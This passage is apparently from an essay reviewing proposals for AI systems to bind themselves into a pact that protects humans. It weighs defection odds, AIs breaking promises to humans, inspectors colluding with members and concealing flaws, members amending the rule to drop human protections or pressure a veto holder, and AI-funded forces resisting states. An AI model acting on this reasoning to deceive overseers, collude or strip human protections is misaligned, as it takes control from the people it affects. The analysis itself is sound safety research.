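3. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that meets the posse's standards, and the Monitor reads it.
4. If the Monitor confirms that it complies, the Gateway launches that version on the network.
5. Before the Monitor expires, a more capable one takes over, so that the checks keep up with the member's growth.

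*Defect or cooperate* calculates how effective the posse must be to deter defection. Suppose ten equally strong systems have incompatible plans for all the matter they can reach. A system that cooperates can expect a tenth of it, provided that nobody else seizes everything. If the posse defeats a defector 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 of the total and defecting is worth 0.01. At 90%, cooperating is worth 0.09 and defecting 0.1, so defecting is better. The break-even point is about 91%. With 100 equal members it would be about 99%, because each member's share would be smaller but a successful defector would still get everything. Reay calls the calculation pessimistic, since many goals would allow members to share resources.

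The pact would protect humans through its conditions for joining. Reay imagines a system that cares only about making paperclips, surrounded by systems friendly to humans. They offer to let it keep its goal if it accepts a restriction against harming humanity, and threaten to delete it if it refuses. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of winning everything in a fight, it should accept any terms that give it more than a 5% share. Binding itself to those terms would then make it reliably safe for humans, even though it is indifferent to them.

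But the founders' goals determine which restriction newcomers have to accept. If the founders were all paperclip makers, the same procedure could require a human-friendly newcomer to give up defending humans.

The Sheriff is the weakest part of the design. To defeat a rogue AI that is improving itself, the Sheriff has to improve even faster, and its code may then become too complex for any member or Monitor to check in time. Reay admits that such a Sheriff could persuade humanity to hand over the whole network and then kill the other members. He answers that a short, limited task leaves less room for misunderstanding than running the world indefinitely. That makes an honest mistake less likely, but the posse would still have to trust its most powerful program when nobody could inspect it. One reader of the essays raised a more basic objection, that the plan depends on being able to kill a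 rogue AI and Reay had not explained how.

Later deals can also weaken a promise to an early member. Suppose the posse sets aside 100 units of resources and expects to make five deals, so it promises each newcomer 20. If it ends up making ten, it can't keep all its promises. Reay considered promising each newcomer an equal share of the 100, whatever the final number. But a newcomer could then split itself into copies. If four others join and it enters as six, there are ten shares of 10, and it collects 60 instead of the 20 it would get as one member. Reay suggests giving less to near-identical newcomers, or giving each newcomer an amount based on what it adds to the posse.

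The promise to humans would be the earliest one. Each powerful newcomer might ask for some of the land, energy or computing power reserved for humans, and the members might find each concession worth making. If each concession gave away 5% of what was left, humans would have about 36% of their original share after 20 concessions.

### Promises that only AI systems can check

Yudkowsky and Soares reject relying on such promises. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in their supplement, considers a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers to spend a large part of the universe's resources on human welfare if humans let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break its word. They argue that human honour grew out of particular shortcuts in evolution, which training is unlikely to reproduce, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for cheating.

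A binding commitment would solve this if humans could tell a real one from a fake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. But dealers who recognise an ignorant buyer will bring out the broken cars. An AI could likewise keep its promises to systems that can read its mind and break those it makes to humans. A young AI might also be sincere but wrong about what its mature version will do.

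Under a pact, other members could read an AI's promise on humans' behalf and punish the AI for breaking it, so humans would not need to be strong themselves. Members could make this help reliable by binding themselves to provide it, but they would first have to want to help.

It also matters which side has to deliver last. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal in which a misaligned AI helps humans now, for example by demonstrating how it could deceive them, and the humans hold most of its payment in escrow until they can judge whether it cooperated. They can partly check such a deal because the AI delivers while it is still weak. A promise of protection reverses the order, because humans give up power first and the AI has to keep delivering after it has become strong.

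Both sides of the debate cite the treaties between European settlers and Native Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these treaties show the strong drop agreements once the weak can no longer resist. Assadi replies that breaking them hurt the United States, because other tribes then had trouble taking American offers seriously. Both points can be true, but the damage to America's reputation did not save the Cherokees' land.

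### Orangutans in human society

Even a pact that protected humans from force might leave them with very little. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes bringing AI systems into a framework of voluntary cooperation, in which each is a small player and so has an interest in upholding the rules. A reader replied that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which are bad at participating in human society. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but those abilities haven't given them a place in the economy.

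The same reader pointed out that humans make systematic mistakes, so they could agree to trades that harm them. A rule against theft would allow this. To forbid such trades, the pact would need a test of what is good for humans, which would require solving much of the alignment problem that voluntary trade was supposed to avoid.

Assadi answered comparisons with animals by saying that humans can communicate and negotiate. A man selling ice cream on a beach is far less organised than Amazon, yet Amazon doesn't seize his stock. Filan accepted this as evidence that few differences in ability rule out cooperation, but not as evidence that none do. He suggested that accurately simulating other agents might be an ability humans couldn't match. Verifiable self-binding could be another, since humans might understand the pact but still be unable to make a commitment that its members would trust.

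### When humans have to bargain from outside

If the pact leaves humans out, they may still be able to live in peace with its members, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In Goldstein's model, two sides with equal chances of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources can each expect to end up with 40% of the original total. Any division that gives both more than 40% is better for them than war. But suppose the AI systems put their chance of winning at 70% and the humans put theirs at 60%. The AI systems would then insist on at least 56% and the humans on at least 48%. No division can satisfy both, because these shares add up to 104%.

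Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because the two sides would have no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from and might analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may never accept that an AI can be a serious opponent, and will assume that humans are certain to win.

Some bargains would also upset the balance they were meant to preserve. Accepting an off switch would weaken AI systems in the next dispute, while permission for even limited self-improvement would strengthen them. A pact could help if AI systems could bind themselves, in a way humans could check, not to exploit their later strength.

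Rules that limit human wars often rely on similarity, as when each side spares the other's cities because it has cities of its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests creating such similarities, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

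His analysis covers AI systems of roughly human power. If they were vastly stronger, fighting humans would be so easy that they would have little reason to bargain.

AI systems could even use the pact against humans. Goldstein describes AI systems pooling money for police forces that protect them from rogue humans and rogue AI systems, and that grow until they can resist small states. Reliable cooperation helps AI systems pursue any shared aim, including one that harms humans.

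### Could humans check the pact?

Humans would need to know that the rule covers them and that the members are really bound by it. They could check the rule's coverage fairly easily if the members published it and put enforcement in a small program. Checking that the members are bound is harder, because inspection has limits and the members may be much more capable than their inspectors.

AI systems could offer safeguards, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that humans couldn't tell whether they were sound. A system clever enough to design good safeguards could also leave itself a way round them. They are equally sceptical of mathematical proof. They know of nothing one could prove about an AI dealing with an unknown outside world that would mean the AI was good for everyone.

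Narrower theorems can be enough for a pact. As with the Airlock, a simple checking program would let humans accept proofs from an AI they don't trust. The remaining danger is that humans choose the wrong statement to prove. For example, a proof that no member can fire weapons at a city would not rule out a member cutting off the city's water.

Where proof is impossible, humans could use other AI systems as inspectors. They could test an inspector by hiding flaws in sample commitments. If they hid 20 flaws and the inspector found them all, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of flaws of that kind. But the test covers only flaws that humans can invent, and an inspector that sided with the pact's members could report all 20 planted flaws and still conceal a real one in an actual commitment. Inspectors with goals opposed to the members' would be more useful, as long as they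 didn't reach an agreement with the members.

Humans could instead start with a weak inspector that they understand and have each inspector approve a slightly stronger successor, much as Reay's Monitors replace one another. However, errors would accumulate. If each of 50 handovers had a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were sound would be only about 61%.

### When the members agree to change the rule

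A member that can't leave the pact on its own may still be able to change it with the others' agreement. Parties to a contract can usually release each other this way, and the members will need some way to correct mistakes. If humans benefit from the rule but aren't parties to it, the members can change it without their consent. An amendment that removed humans' protection could leave every voting member better off. Even a safe Pareto improvement guarantees only that the players, here the members, end up no worse off.

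Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and easily defeat them in a war. He thinks the other states refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that such a plot is hard to organise. Whoever suggests it first risks punishment, and each person they approach might report them.

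Conditional commitments make it easier for members to drop humans from the pact. A member could bind itself to vote for the change only if enough others did the same, so it would never have to act alone. The pact could treat such an offer as a breach, but a majority that wanted the change could repeal that clause first.

Requiring a unanimous vote to amend the pact would make its protections for humans harder to remove, just as requiring unanimity makes a pact harder to form. If each of ten members independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to drop those protections, the amendment would pass 97% of the time under a six-vote majority rule, but only about 11% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. Members that share a developer or training method would probably vote alike, so the protection could be much weaker than this suggests. Unanimity would also let one hostile member block a necessary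 correction.

Humans could hold a veto through a cryptographic key that every amendment needs to take effect. The members might then try to persuade or threaten whoever held the key. Or they might leave the text alone and weaken it through interpretation, as the League's members did in 1921. For example, they could replace the expert that decides what counts as an attack, or narrow the definition of a human. The veto would therefore have to cover the definitions and the choice of expert as well as the rule.

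With such a veto, self-binding could protect humans even from members whose goals later turned against them. But somebody would have to install the veto while the members either wanted humans to have it or were too weak to refuse.
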